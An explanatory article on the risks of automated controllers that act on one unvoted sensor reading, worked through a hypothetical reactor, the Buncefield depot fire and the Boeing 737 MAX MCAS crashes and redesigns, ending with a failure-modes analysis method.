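# Single-sensor dependence in automated control and the case for redundant inputs

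## What it means for a controller to act on one measurement

An automatic control system depends on a single sensor when it acts on one measurement of a quantity without comparing it with any other evidence of that quantity. A reading used this way is an unvoted measurement. Household thermostats work this way, as do most control loops in refineries and chemical plants, usually without harm. Single-sensor dependence becomes a safety problem when a false reading can drive the equipment into danger before a person or another system intervenes, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means measuring the same quantity with several sensors and using a rule to combine their readings.

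These controllers work by feedback. The University of Alaska Fairbanks technicians' course *PRT 140* describes a repeating cycle of four steps: measure the variable, compare it with the desired value (the setpoint), calculate the change needed, and make the change. Most industrial controllers calculate the change using proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms based on the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. The accumulated term causes much of the trouble with false readings because it keeps growing as long as the reading and the setpoint differ, and the controller keeps moving the valve.

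### From the reactor to the coolant valve

In a hypothetical plant, a tank holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and coolant flows through a jacket around the tank. The reactor runs at 80 °C and must not reach 120 °C. A controller sets the coolant flow based on one temperature reading.

The numbers are made up, but the setup is a standard test case in process control. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which tests language-model agents on plant faults, simulates the same kind of reactor, with a controller that holds the temperature by adjusting a coolant valve. The simulated faults (fouling, a weakening pump, a cooling failure) are all in the equipment, whereas the fault considered here is in the thermometer.

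A reading starts at the sensing element, which may be a thermocouple (two joined metals that produce a small voltage depending on temperature) or a resistance thermometer (a fine platinum wire whose resistance rises as it warms). A transmitter converts the signal into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA) and sends it down a cable to the control computer. If the transmitter spans 0 to 200 °C, 80 °C is sent as 10.4 mA. The computer converts the current back into degrees, compares the result with the setpoint, calculates a new coolant flow and sends a command to the actuator, the motor or air-driven piston that moves the valve. Everything from the sensing element to the number the controller receives makes up one channel.

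A channel can go wrong at any of these points. *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) lists faults in common sensor types. Several of them make a thermometer read low, which is the dangerous direction for a cooled reactor. When the bond between a thermocouple and a surface degrades, the junction can be cooler than the surface. When the insulation in a resistance thermometer breaks down, the coils can short, which lowers the resistance and therefore the reading. Long exposure to high temperatures can shift a resistance thermometer's reading by several degrees a year.

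*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns of blockages where the sensor meets the process and of technicians accidentally changing a transmitter's range. If someone resets the reactor's transmitter to span 0 to 250 °C while the computer is still set for 0 to 200 °C, the computer will read a true temperature of 80 °C as 64 °C.

Valves also fail, and HSE describes actuators as frequently the most unreliable part of a plant's shutdown system. But a jammed coolant valve shows up in the temperature reading. If that reading is false, a controller that relies on it alone has no other measurement to reveal the error.

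### Detected failures and valid but wrong readings

Some faults are easy to recognise. If the cable breaks, the current falls to zero, which doesn't correspond to any temperature in the transmitter's range. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, made this a convention called NE 43. According to Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information*, a current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, and one of 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, is a failure signal. A transmitter that detects a fault in itself can deliberately send a current outside the measuring band. The computer then marks the reading invalid.

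That is a detected failure, and engineers can decide in advance whether the system should respond by sounding an alarm, freezing the valve, opening the coolant fully or shutting the reactor down. NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021) describes a main benefit of the convention as giving the control system an early failure signal so that it can limit the effects.

If the transmitter sticks at 10.0 mA, the computer reads 75 °C. That is an ordinary temperature for this reactor and well inside the measuring band, so the computer marks the reading good. The reading is valid but wrong, and no check on the signal's limits will catch it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* notes that a faulty sensor on an aircraft may likewise go on producing plausible numbers.

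Balaban and colleagues sort faulty signals by their shape, which determines what the control loop does next. In the table, x is the true temperature, y is the reading, and the fault sizes are invented.

| Fault | Reading | Effect on a reactor with its setpoint at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (bias) | y = x − 5 | Settles at 85 °C; the display shows 80 |
| Drift | y = x − 5t, with t in years | Creeps from 80 to 85 °C over a year; the display shows 80 throughout |
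| Scaling | y = 0.8x | Settles at 100 °C; the display shows 80 |
| Stuck | y = 75 | Coolant flow falls, the reactor heats up, and the display shows 75 |
| Spiking | y = x, with brief false jumps | The valve jerks at each jump, then recovers |

The temperatures in the first three rows follow from algebra. A controller with an accumulated-error term settles only when the reading y equals 80, so the actual temperature x settles at whatever value produces that reading. The scaling row shows the technician's mistake described above, which leaves the reactor 20 degrees too hot while the display looks normal. In these three cases, good control hides the fault by bringing the reading back to the setpoint.

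Valid but wrong readings are hard for a controller with one sensor to detect because it has nothing to compare them with. If the temperature reading from a reactor falls by five degrees, either the reactor has cooled or the thermometer has gone wrong. The controller receives only the sum of the true temperature and the error, and it cannot separate them without further evidence. Ordinary feedback control treats the error as zero.

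A stuck reading is worse than a modest offset because it breaks the feedback altogether. With an offset, the loop still responds to the reactor and settles at a fixed but wrong temperature. If the reading is stuck below the setpoint, the error never shrinks, whatever the valve does. In the running example, the controller responds by halving the cooling, and the true temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, which leaves 20 minutes before it climbs from 80 to 120 °C.

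Process engineers call such an interval the process safety time. *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), defines it as the time allowed for bringing the process to a safe state. That time has to cover noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the coolant to take effect. The steady rise of 2 °C a minute also makes the example easier than many real cases. Reactions that release heat generally speed up as they warm, and HSE singles them out as tending to be unstable and especially demanding to control.

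Some sensor faults can be detected from the signal alone. *What are your voting system options?*, an article in Control Global, a trade magazine for process engineers, notes that a healthy transmitter's output keeps changing with the process, so a perfectly flat line is suspicious. A check for flat lines could therefore detect a stuck reading. It would not detect an offset, because a thermometer that reads five degrees low fluctuates as much as a correct one.

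### Control, protection and voting

Plants that handle dangerous processes normally use separate systems to run the process and to stop it. The basic process control system holds temperatures, levels and flows near their setpoints, and HSE notes that companies install it primarily for economic reasons. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it intervenes only when some quantity crosses a limit. It then trips, meaning it forces the plant into a safe state. For the reactor, that might mean closing the feed and fully opening the coolant valve.

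The division affects how much anyone may expect of the controller. HSE tells companies to treat a control system failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count the control system as a defence against one. It also bars them from claiming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. It is therefore sensible to assume that the reactor's thermometer will at some point give the controller a wrong reading. The protection system can guard against this only if it does not rely on the same thermometer, because a trip set at 110 °C will not activate if it receives the stuck reading of 75 °C.

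At 03:05 one morning in December 2005, the level gauge reading on a tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, froze while petrol kept flowing in, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards. The gauge had stuck intermittently since a service that August. Three alarms depended on it, and none could sound because the frozen reading stayed below all three alarm levels.

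The tank also had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the inlet valves. The switch did not work because it needed a padlock to keep a lever in its working position, and the people who installed it did not know that. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge froze, and the vapour exploded shortly after six. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. At Buncefield, people were working from the gauge without an automatic controller, but the stuck reading misled them in the same way. All three alarms relied on that gauge, so they failed together.

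The switch also illustrates a general weakness of protection systems. They are passive until needed, and, as NTNU points out, their failures can stay hidden until the next test or emergency. Many faults in a control loop, by contrast, soon disturb the process because the loop works constantly.

Voting can keep one false reading from determining what the system does. Several channels measure the same quantity, and the system acts only when enough of them meet the condition for action. Engineers write the rule as MooN, or "M out of N". Under two-out-of-three voting (2oo3), for example, a reactor trips when at least two of its three temperature channels read above the limit. A single faulty channel therefore cannot block a needed trip by sticking low or cause a false one by sticking high.

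A controller needs a number rather than the yes or no that a trip needs, so the usual method is median selection, in which the computer takes the middle of three readings. If they are 75, 80 and 81, the controller gets 80 rather than the stuck thermometer's 75. ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, reports that the chemical companies Monsanto and Solutia fitted three electrodes to their acidity control loops and used the middle signal. It explains that two are not enough because people who believe the reading from a single electrode will pick a favourite when they have two. Three sensors can still give a wrong value, since one cause can make most of them wrong together.

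### Learned controllers

A person chooses the formula for a PID controller and knows which reading goes into it. A learned controller instead uses a mapping from inputs to actions that was fitted to data or found by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method, an algorithm tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the mapping to reduce a total penalty. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives an example much like the reactor. The state consists of a temperature and a concentration, the actions include raising the coolant flow, and the penalty increases with distance from the target.

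The survey's mathematics assumes that the controller knows the state x, whereas a controller in a real plant has only readings of x. The survey treats incomplete knowledge of the state as a speciality within the field, and that speciality is the relevant one for studying sensor faults.

PID still dominates basic control, as Bloor and colleagues say, but learned controllers are now used outside the laboratory. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control equipment, announced with ENEOS Materials that a chemical plant would officially adopt its reinforcement-learning algorithm after a field test of almost a year on a distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article Yokogawa sponsored, the algorithm had run for more than four years. The algorithm took over two valves that operators had been adjusting about every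 15 minutes. ENEOS kept fixed limits on its actions, left the existing alarms and interlocks active, and let operators switch it off.

HSE's guidance describes learning systems in direct control of a process as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks. The word "novel" shows the guidance's age, since most of its dated references come from the 1980s and 1990s. The advice to assess the risks still holds up well, partly because it is harder to tell which inputs matter to a learned controller than to a PID controller. An engineer can see from a drawing which thermometer drives a PID loop, but a learned controller may receive forty inputs and in practice depend mainly on one, which a drawing will not show.

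### When one transmitter is acceptable

Industry has reasons for not giving every controller three sensors. A typical refinery, chemical plant or paper mill has between 500 and 5,000 basic controllers, according to Desborough and Miller of Honeywell (2002). That most of these run on one transmitter is common knowledge among engineers more than a published statistic, but the conference abstract *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value* (2021) is consistent with it. The abstract reports that many plants went from one or two sensors to three for their critical loops, which implies that the other loops kept one or two.

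Tripling the transmitters on 5,000 single-sensor loops would mean 10,000 more instruments to buy, calibrate and repair. Most of them would guard against nothing worse than a batch of poor product. Aircraft designers face a harsher version of this trade-off. Balaban and colleagues mention sensors with up to fourfold redundancy, but also note that each extra sensor takes up space, uses power, and adds weight and complexity.

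The conditions under which one sensor is enough have to be settled for each loop, because banning single sensors outright would rule out thousands of harmless loops and allowing them everywhere would permit the reactor's. For the reactor, much depends on facts the example has not yet given: how far the controller can close the coolant valve, whether a separate thermometer can trip the plant, and whether anyone would notice within 20 minutes that the display had stopped changing.

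## The Boeing 737 MAX: how one sensor moved the stabilizer, and what replaced the design

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle airliner that began carrying passengers in May 2017. Within two years, two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Each aircraft had a second sensor measuring the same quantity, but MCAS did not use it.

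### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. A 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing with the airflow.

Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator. The elevator is the hinged rear edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can also tilt the whole stabilizer, using switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. This is called trimming. If the stabilizer tilts too far the wrong way, the elevator cannot overcome it.

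The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. According to a review by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), these engines made the control column feel too light in a few situations, such as a hard turn or the approach to a stall. FAA rules require a heavier pull in those situations, and Boeing chose to meet them with software called MCAS. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, which made the column harder to pull back.

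Airliners rarely enter those conditions, so losing MCAS would have done little harm on an ordinary flight. The danger was that MCAS could activate when it wasn't needed. A designer who considered only the loss of MCAS would have missed that danger. The reactor's coolant controller is different because it has to work all the time.

### How one reading could move the stabilizer again and again

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. At low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect, a single command could move it up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Commands were smaller at higher speeds. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, MCAS reversed its nose-down movement and reset once the angle of attack fell back below the threshold.

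A vane that read falsely high broke this sequence just as a stuck thermometer breaks the reactor's control loop. The reading stayed above the threshold however far the nose dropped. MCAS would have given one command and stopped if a lower reading had been the only way to reset it, but the original logic also reset it whenever a pilot used the trim switches and let go. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS gave another full command, starting from the stabilizer's current position.

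A pilot who feels the nose drop will naturally trim it back up. Under this logic, each correction, however brief, led to another nose-down command. If the pilot reverses c degrees of each command, then after n rounds the stabilizer is n × (2.5 − c) degrees further nose-down than at the start. As an invented example, suppose the pilot reverses 1.5 degrees each time and takes six seconds to do so. Each round then lasts about 20 seconds, and four rounds leave the stabilizer 4 degrees further nose-down in under a minute and a half.

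The pilots could prevent this by trimming back the full amount every time. They could also flip two cutout switches, which shut down the electric trim motor and MCAS with it, and then trim by hand. Either response required them to work out what was happening while the aircraft kept pitching down.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta and crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Indonesian investigators, quoted by the FAA, concluded that nobody had noticed the error during the repair. They could not confirm that mechanics had properly done the installation test, which would have revealed it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020)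 reports at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor.

The FAA uses this sensor as an example of "valid erroneous" data, meaning a valid but wrong reading. The electrical circuit was sound, so the unit that processes the vane's signal passed the wrong value on as valid.

The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight followed the runaway-stabilizer checklist, used the cutout switches and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded from the flight data that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could diagnose and handle it using existing procedures. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure. It also told Boeing to address the software, but the MAX kept flying with the original MCAS while that work was pending.

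### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Three days later, the FAA grounded the MAX. The wreckage showed that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, and satellite tracking data suggested a link with the Lion Air crash.

Investigators have not agreed on why the vane failed. The Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a bird might have struck it soon after takeoff. The Ethiopian investigators found no evidence of damage in flight and cited the lack of physical clues, such as a dead bird near the flight path. According to the NTSB, nobody recovered the sensor, and the two sides made only a partial search, a week after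 the crash. The absence of a dead bird is therefore weak evidence against a strike, and neither side can prove its case without the sensor.

The French accident investigation bureau, BEA (2023), refers to the "rupture" of the vane, a word that fits physical damage better than an electrical fault. It accepts the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS's role. Its comments mainly concern the crew's performance, especially between the vane's failure and the first MCAS command.

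A calibration test can catch a sensor like Lion Air's before takeoff, but no ground test can prevent a bird strike from damaging a sensor in flight. The original MCAS would have responded in the same way to any vane that kept reading high, whatever the cause.

### How one sensor came to be accepted

Aircraft designers decide how much protection a design needs against each possible failure by assessing how bad the consequences would be. For a false MCAS command, the consequences depended heavily on how quickly the pilots responded. Assuming that they will recognise the stabilizer movement and stop it within seconds makes the command seem manageable and a second sensor seem optional, but the same command can destroy the aircraft if they take much longer.

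Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests* says that neither crew reacted as Boeing's hazard assessment had anticipated. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blames faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, flawed design criteria, and pressure to keep up production. In effect, Boeing relied on the pilots for protection that comparing the two vanes could have provided.

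The pilots were a poor substitute because the bad vane affected them too. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a faulty vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude on the pilots' displays. In both accidents it also set off the stick shaker, a device that noisily vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The crews therefore had to diagnose an unexpected stabilizer movement with wrong readings on their displays and the controls shaking. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, since one fault both triggered MCAS and made it harder for the pilots to stop it.

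The crews also lacked information. The committee found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS from material for pilots and rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. A warning called AOA DISAGREE was supposed to alert pilots on every MAX when the two vanes gave different readings, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The display software could thus compare the vanes while MCAS relied on one, so Boeing could fix the basic weakness without installing another sensor.

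Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its verdict on Boeing and the regulator may have some political slant. The staff had extensive evidence, including about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They found that the project's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it and that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators also faulted the design, telling victims' families that MCAS had relied too heavily on a single input.

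According to the committee, both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in under five months. An assessment of a single-sensor design can satisfy the rules as the assessors understand them and still depend on an untested assumption about human behavior.

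### The 2020 redesign

The FAA required changes to how MCAS starts, how often it can act and how far it can move the stabilizer before it let the MAX return to service. The two flight control computers now receive readings from both vanes. If two valid readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. It also switches off Speed Trim, the broader stabilizer function that includes MCAS, and warning lights come on to alert the crew.

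The limit could not be much tighter without causing false alarms. Boeing based it on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on brief, normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. A vane that reads 5 degrees high can therefore pass the check, while one that reads 15 degrees high will fail.

With only two vanes, the computer can detect a disagreement, such as readings of 20 and 4 degrees, but can't identify which reading is wrong. Switching MCAS off is an acceptable response because the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing and the FAA tested the MAX's stall behaviour with and without MCAS, and the FAA found that the aircraft complied in both cases. The reactor's controller can't simply stop cooling when two thermometers disagree, so the engineers would have to define some other safe response, such as a trip.

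The new logic also lets MCAS act only once for each period of high angle of attack. A pilot's use of the trim switches pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. MCAS may then continue, but its total movement of the stabilizer during that period cannot exceed one full command of at most 2.5 degrees. The angle of attack has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again.

MCAS also starts only if the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it after the aircraft has entered the conditions in which MCAS operates, with the flaps up and the pilots flying by hand. A vane that has read above the threshold continuously since takeoff would therefore not start MCAS, even if there were no second vane. This protects against a constant error, such as a bad calibration, but not against a vane that breaks later in the flight and suddenly reads high.

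As a final limit, the software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first acted, and shuts down MCAS and Speed Trim if the difference becomes too large. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the limit to be reached, given the other changes, but if it is, the limit does not require the crew to diagnose anything.

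### The middle of three values

Two readings that pass the 5.5-degree check can still differ, but MCAS needs a single input value. The software therefore takes the middle of three values: the left vane's reading, the right vane's reading and its own previous output. Median selection with three sensors would use three current measurements, while this method uses only two.

If the vanes read 9 and 4 degrees and the previous output was 4, the new output stays at 4. Averaging the vanes would have given 6.5. The FAA says the rule is meant to handle a faulty vane whose reading swings by small amounts. If one vane swings between 1 and 7 while the other stays at 4, and the previous output was 4, the output stays at 4.

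Under this rule, the output rises only if both vanes read above it and falls only if both read below it. One falsely high vane therefore cannot raise the output above the correct vane's reading, but it can keep the output from falling. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the left vane always reads 5 degrees too high and the right vane is correct.

| True angle | Left vane | Right vane | Previous output | New output |
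|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The output follows the correct vane while the angle of attack rises. When the angle falls, the output first sticks at 8 degrees and then follows the faulty vane, staying as much as 5 degrees too high. The error cannot exceed the difference between the vanes, because the middle value is never outside the range of their two readings. If the output falls late, MCAS resets late, and the stabilizer may stay nose-down longer than it should. The delay does not produce a second command, because MCAS cannot act again until it has reset.

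A vane that reads falsely low can keep the output too low when the angle of attack really rises, so MCAS may start late or not at all. This error is better to risk here than a false command, which pushes the nose down, because a missing command only leaves the control column somewhat light.

### MCAS can still run on one vane

The MCAS design that the FAA approved can still operate with one angle-of-attack (AoA) vane. If the computers detect a failure in the other vane, such as a broken wire or a short in its circuit, they discard its reading and MCAS continues on the remaining one. The 5.5-degree check and the middle-value rule then no longer apply, because there is no second reading to compare. This is an exception to Boeing's 2019 statement on the Lion Air investigation, which said that MCAS "will now only turn on if both AoA sensors agree".

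In that state MCAS again acts on one vane's reading without checking it against another, because it shuts down when two vanes disagree but not when only one is available. The crew may not learn of the condition until the descent, when a checklist step brings up a warning light.

The FAA gives several reasons for allowing this. Allowing it keeps MCAS and Speed Trim available after a single detected failure. The FAA considers a second independent failure during the same flight extremely improbable. If the remaining vane did fail, MCAS could give the stabilizer only one command, of up to 2.5 degrees.

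The probability argument depends on failures being independent, so it does not cover a single cause, such as ice, that disables both vanes. It is also less convincing for a fault that exists before takeoff, since a badly calibrated vane does not need to fail during the flight. The comparison should expose a large calibration error as soon as the flaps are up on the first flight after installation, unless, by an unlucky coincidence, the other vane's circuit has already failed. The FAA's case also rests on the limit of one command, which is the stronger part of the argument because it still applies if the probability estimate is wrong.

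### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) originally wanted a third sensor. According to Aviation Week, EASA agreed in January 2021 to let the MAX fly again after Boeing committed to developing a "synthetic" sensor, which would draw on data from other sources. Boeing now calls the resulting system the enhanced angle-of-attack system.

The "synthetic" checks that Boeing describes mostly test whether a vane behaves as it should, and they do not amount to a third reading of the angle. Boeing explains three of the five monitors. Two check that the vane briefly swings to a high value as the nose comes up during takeoff, and that it returns to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. The third, for bird strikes, looks for a vane that swings to a very high value and also loses the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

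If a vane fails one of these checks, the software either blocks its reading or replaces it with a default value, and shows the pilots an "AOA FAIL" message identifying the left or right vane. This improves on the 2020 comparison because each monitor checks a vane against known behaviour and can identify the faulty one. It also protects the airspeed and altitude calculations, not only MCAS, because the software can stop bad data before it reaches them.

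Boeing has added a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had asked for a way to silence it because the constant noise and vibration could interfere with flying the aircraft. Boeing presents the switch as a backup in case the monitors fail to detect a bad reading.

Boeing says its engineers found every angle-of-attack sensor failure in several million 737 NG and MAX flight records, and that the new monitors would have caught them all. In this account, Boeing does not name any outside body that has checked the result, or say how many failures there were or how often the monitors would have rejected a healthy vane. The result is encouraging, but the monitors could still miss a kind of failure that has not yet occurred.

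Flight tests provide other evidence that the system works. Boeing's test pilots simulated faults in flight, and one pilot reported that the monitors detected them and gave the right indications. Certification tests for the 737 MAX 10 also covered the enhanced system. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours for the whole programme, which also tested much else, including brakes and engine anti-icing.

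### Certification and the retrofit deadlines

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said that it had required changes to the flight control software and the crew alerting system. It certified the MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). CAPA refers to an "enhanced angle of attack sensor", but Boeing describes the stick-shaker switch and new monitoring software for the existing pair of vanes.

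The MAX 10's approval triggered deadlines for the rest of the fleet. A law Congress passed in 2022 requires every MAX to have the enhanced system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or the equivalent. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains how the agency will apply the law. One year after the MAX 10's certification, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate for a MAX without these features. Two years after that, nobody may operate a MAX without them. AVweb gives the dates as October 2027 and October 2029.

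The law requires Boeing to pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Airlines may keep flying existing aircraft with the 2020 protections until the 2029 deadline. Those aircraft still rely mainly on the two-vane comparison and the limits on MCAS. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 10s in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

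### How much the number of sensors mattered

Comparing the two vanes' readings would probably have been enough to prevent the false MCAS commands on both flights, although the missing comparison does not fully explain the accidents. Boeing says one of the two vanes malfunctioned in each accident, so a correct reading was available on the other side. The FAA says the 2020 software blocks MCAS when a vane is damaged or miscalibrated.

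Limiting MCAS to one command might also have prevented the crashes, even if it had still relied on one vane. The FAA found that repeated commands had together moved the stabilizer too far for the crews to counter with the elevator alone. It now accepts operation on one vane partly because MCAS can give only one command. That command can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, as in the old design, but a pilot's correction no longer triggers another. These facts strongly support the view that repetition mattered as much as the number of sensors, though they don't prove it.

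Limits on authority also protect against faults that a second vane cannot detect. While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found a very unlikely failure inside a flight control computer that could move the stabilizer even when the sensor readings were correct, and that required the pilots to react in time. Boeing responded by having each computer check the other's trim commands against its own calculation and block them if the two differ for a total of one second.

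The assumption about pilots is harder to assess because there is so little evidence. A false reading triggered MCAS on three of the flights described here. Two crashed, and the crew of the other, a Lion Air flight, reached their destination safely. After the first crash, the FAA took reassurance from that one success. It later changed its position and required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew completes an emergency procedure.

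BEA's comments are a reason to study the crew's actions as well. The Ethiopian crew had to deal with a failed vane before MCAS activated. Comparing sensor readings inside MCAS would have kept it from moving the stabilizer and repeatedly pushing the nose down, but the stick shaker would still have gone off and the airspeed display would still have been wrong. The pilots would therefore still have faced a confusing failure.

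## Working out what one wrong reading can do

The case for or against a single sensor depends on what happens when that sensor is wrong. Engineers work this out with a failure modes and effects analysis, which the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) defines as a structured, bottom-up evaluation of the effects of each possible failure. A fault tree runs the other way, from an unwanted event down to the failures that could cause it. For one channel, the bottom-up version usually fits on a page:

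1. List every action that depends on the channel, including alarms, trips, displays and other controllers.
2. For each action, suppose that the reading is stuck, too high, too low, drifting or oscillating, and that it arrives marked good.
3. Follow each false reading to a physical outcome, such as a temperature or a loss of airspeed. "Wrong valve command" is too early a place to stop.
4. Record the controller's authority (how far and how fast it can move the equipment), the time before harm, who or what would notice, and whether that detector uses the same sensor.

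People tend to cut short the first step, listing everything that uses the sensor's reading. When Boeing tested how pilots would handle a false MCAS command, its engineers moved the stabilizer in a simulator without simulating a bad vane. The NTSB points out that this left out the other warnings a bad vane sets off. An analysis that began with the vane would have put those distractions into the test.

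### The reactor, row by row

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reactor's one thermometer feeds the coolant controller, the operators' display and an alarm that sounds at 90 °C. The reactor has no separate trip. With full authority, the controller can cut the coolant flow to whatever rate it calculates. In the capped version, the software limits the cut to 10 per cent below the normal rate.

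| False reading | Authority | Physical outcome | Time before harm | Intended detector | Same sensor? | Is one sensor acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 75 °C | Full | Rises 2 °C a minute to 120 °C | 20 minutes | Alarm and display | Yes | No |
| Stuck at 75 °C | Cuts capped at 10 per cent | Settles at 88 °C | No harm | Alarm and display | Yes | Yes |
| 5 °C too low | Full | Settles at 85 °C | No harm | Alarm and display | Yes | Yes |
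| Drifting low by 5 °C a year | Full | Creeps up to 120 °C | 8 years | Yearly calibration | No | Yes, if the calibration happens |
| Oscillating by 5 °C | Full | Swings a few degrees around 80 °C | No harm | Display | Yes | Yes |
| Stuck at 85 °C | Full | Coolant opens fully and the reaction slows | Depends on the feed | Tests of the product | No | Not yet known |

The first two rows differ only in the controller's authority. The sensor and the fault are the same, and the alarm does not sound in either case. The cap also limits the effect of a low reading, however large the error, because a thermometer that reads 50 degrees low cannot make the controller cut the coolant further than one that reads 10 degrees low. With the cap, the scaling fault that left the reactor at 100 °C would leave it at no more than 88 °C.

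The cap has to apply to the total cut, measured from a fixed flow. If it applied to each move separately, as the limit did in the original MCAS, seven successive cuts of 10 per cent would bring the flow down to 48 per cent of normal, and the reactor would be back in the first row.

The 88 °C figure is an assumption, and someone at a real plant would have to establish it with a heat balance or a simulation. Some reactions give off heat faster than the remaining coolant can remove it, and then the temperature never settles. The figure also holds only for a normal load. A reactor that needs extra coolant on a hot day is short of it at the normal flow, even before the controller cuts anything. Operators may need to lift the cap during start-up, when the reactor is cold, and the first row applies while it is off.

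The last row covers too much cooling, which can be unsafe. If the feed keeps running while the reaction slows, unreacted material builds up in the tank and may react all at once when the temperature recovers. To fill in that row, the engineers would need to know how much feed can accumulate.

A separate thermometer that trips the plant at 110 °C could prevent the outcome in the first row. The refining trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time into the time to the trip point and the time left for the trip to work. The reactor takes 15 minutes to climb from 80 to 110 °C, which leaves 5 minutes to close the feed, open the coolant valve and stop the rise. If these steps take 7 minutes, the trip point is too high.

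### Counting on a person to notice

Many analyses list an operator or a pilot in the detector column. In slides on people who take over from automation, Sherry (2025) compares the time from the triggering condition to the hazardous event with the time the person needs to complete the response. The response time is the sum of the times for detection, reaction and the machine's response. At the reactor, the machine's response includes the minutes the coolant takes to bring the temperature under control.

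Process engineers often assume that an operator succeeds nine times out of ten. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper from the safety consultancy exida, attaches conditions to that figure. The operator must have ample indications that the plant needs a shutdown, training in the response, and more than 20 minutes to carry it out. Someone must also watch the process at all times, with relief for breaks.

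The uncapped reactor fails these conditions. Its only thermometer gives no sign of trouble. An alarm at 90 °C from a second thermometer would leave the operator 15 minutes. Even an alarm at the instant the reading stuck would leave exactly 20 minutes, with no margin. The reactor therefore needs a trip or a cap, with a well-trained operator as an additional safeguard.

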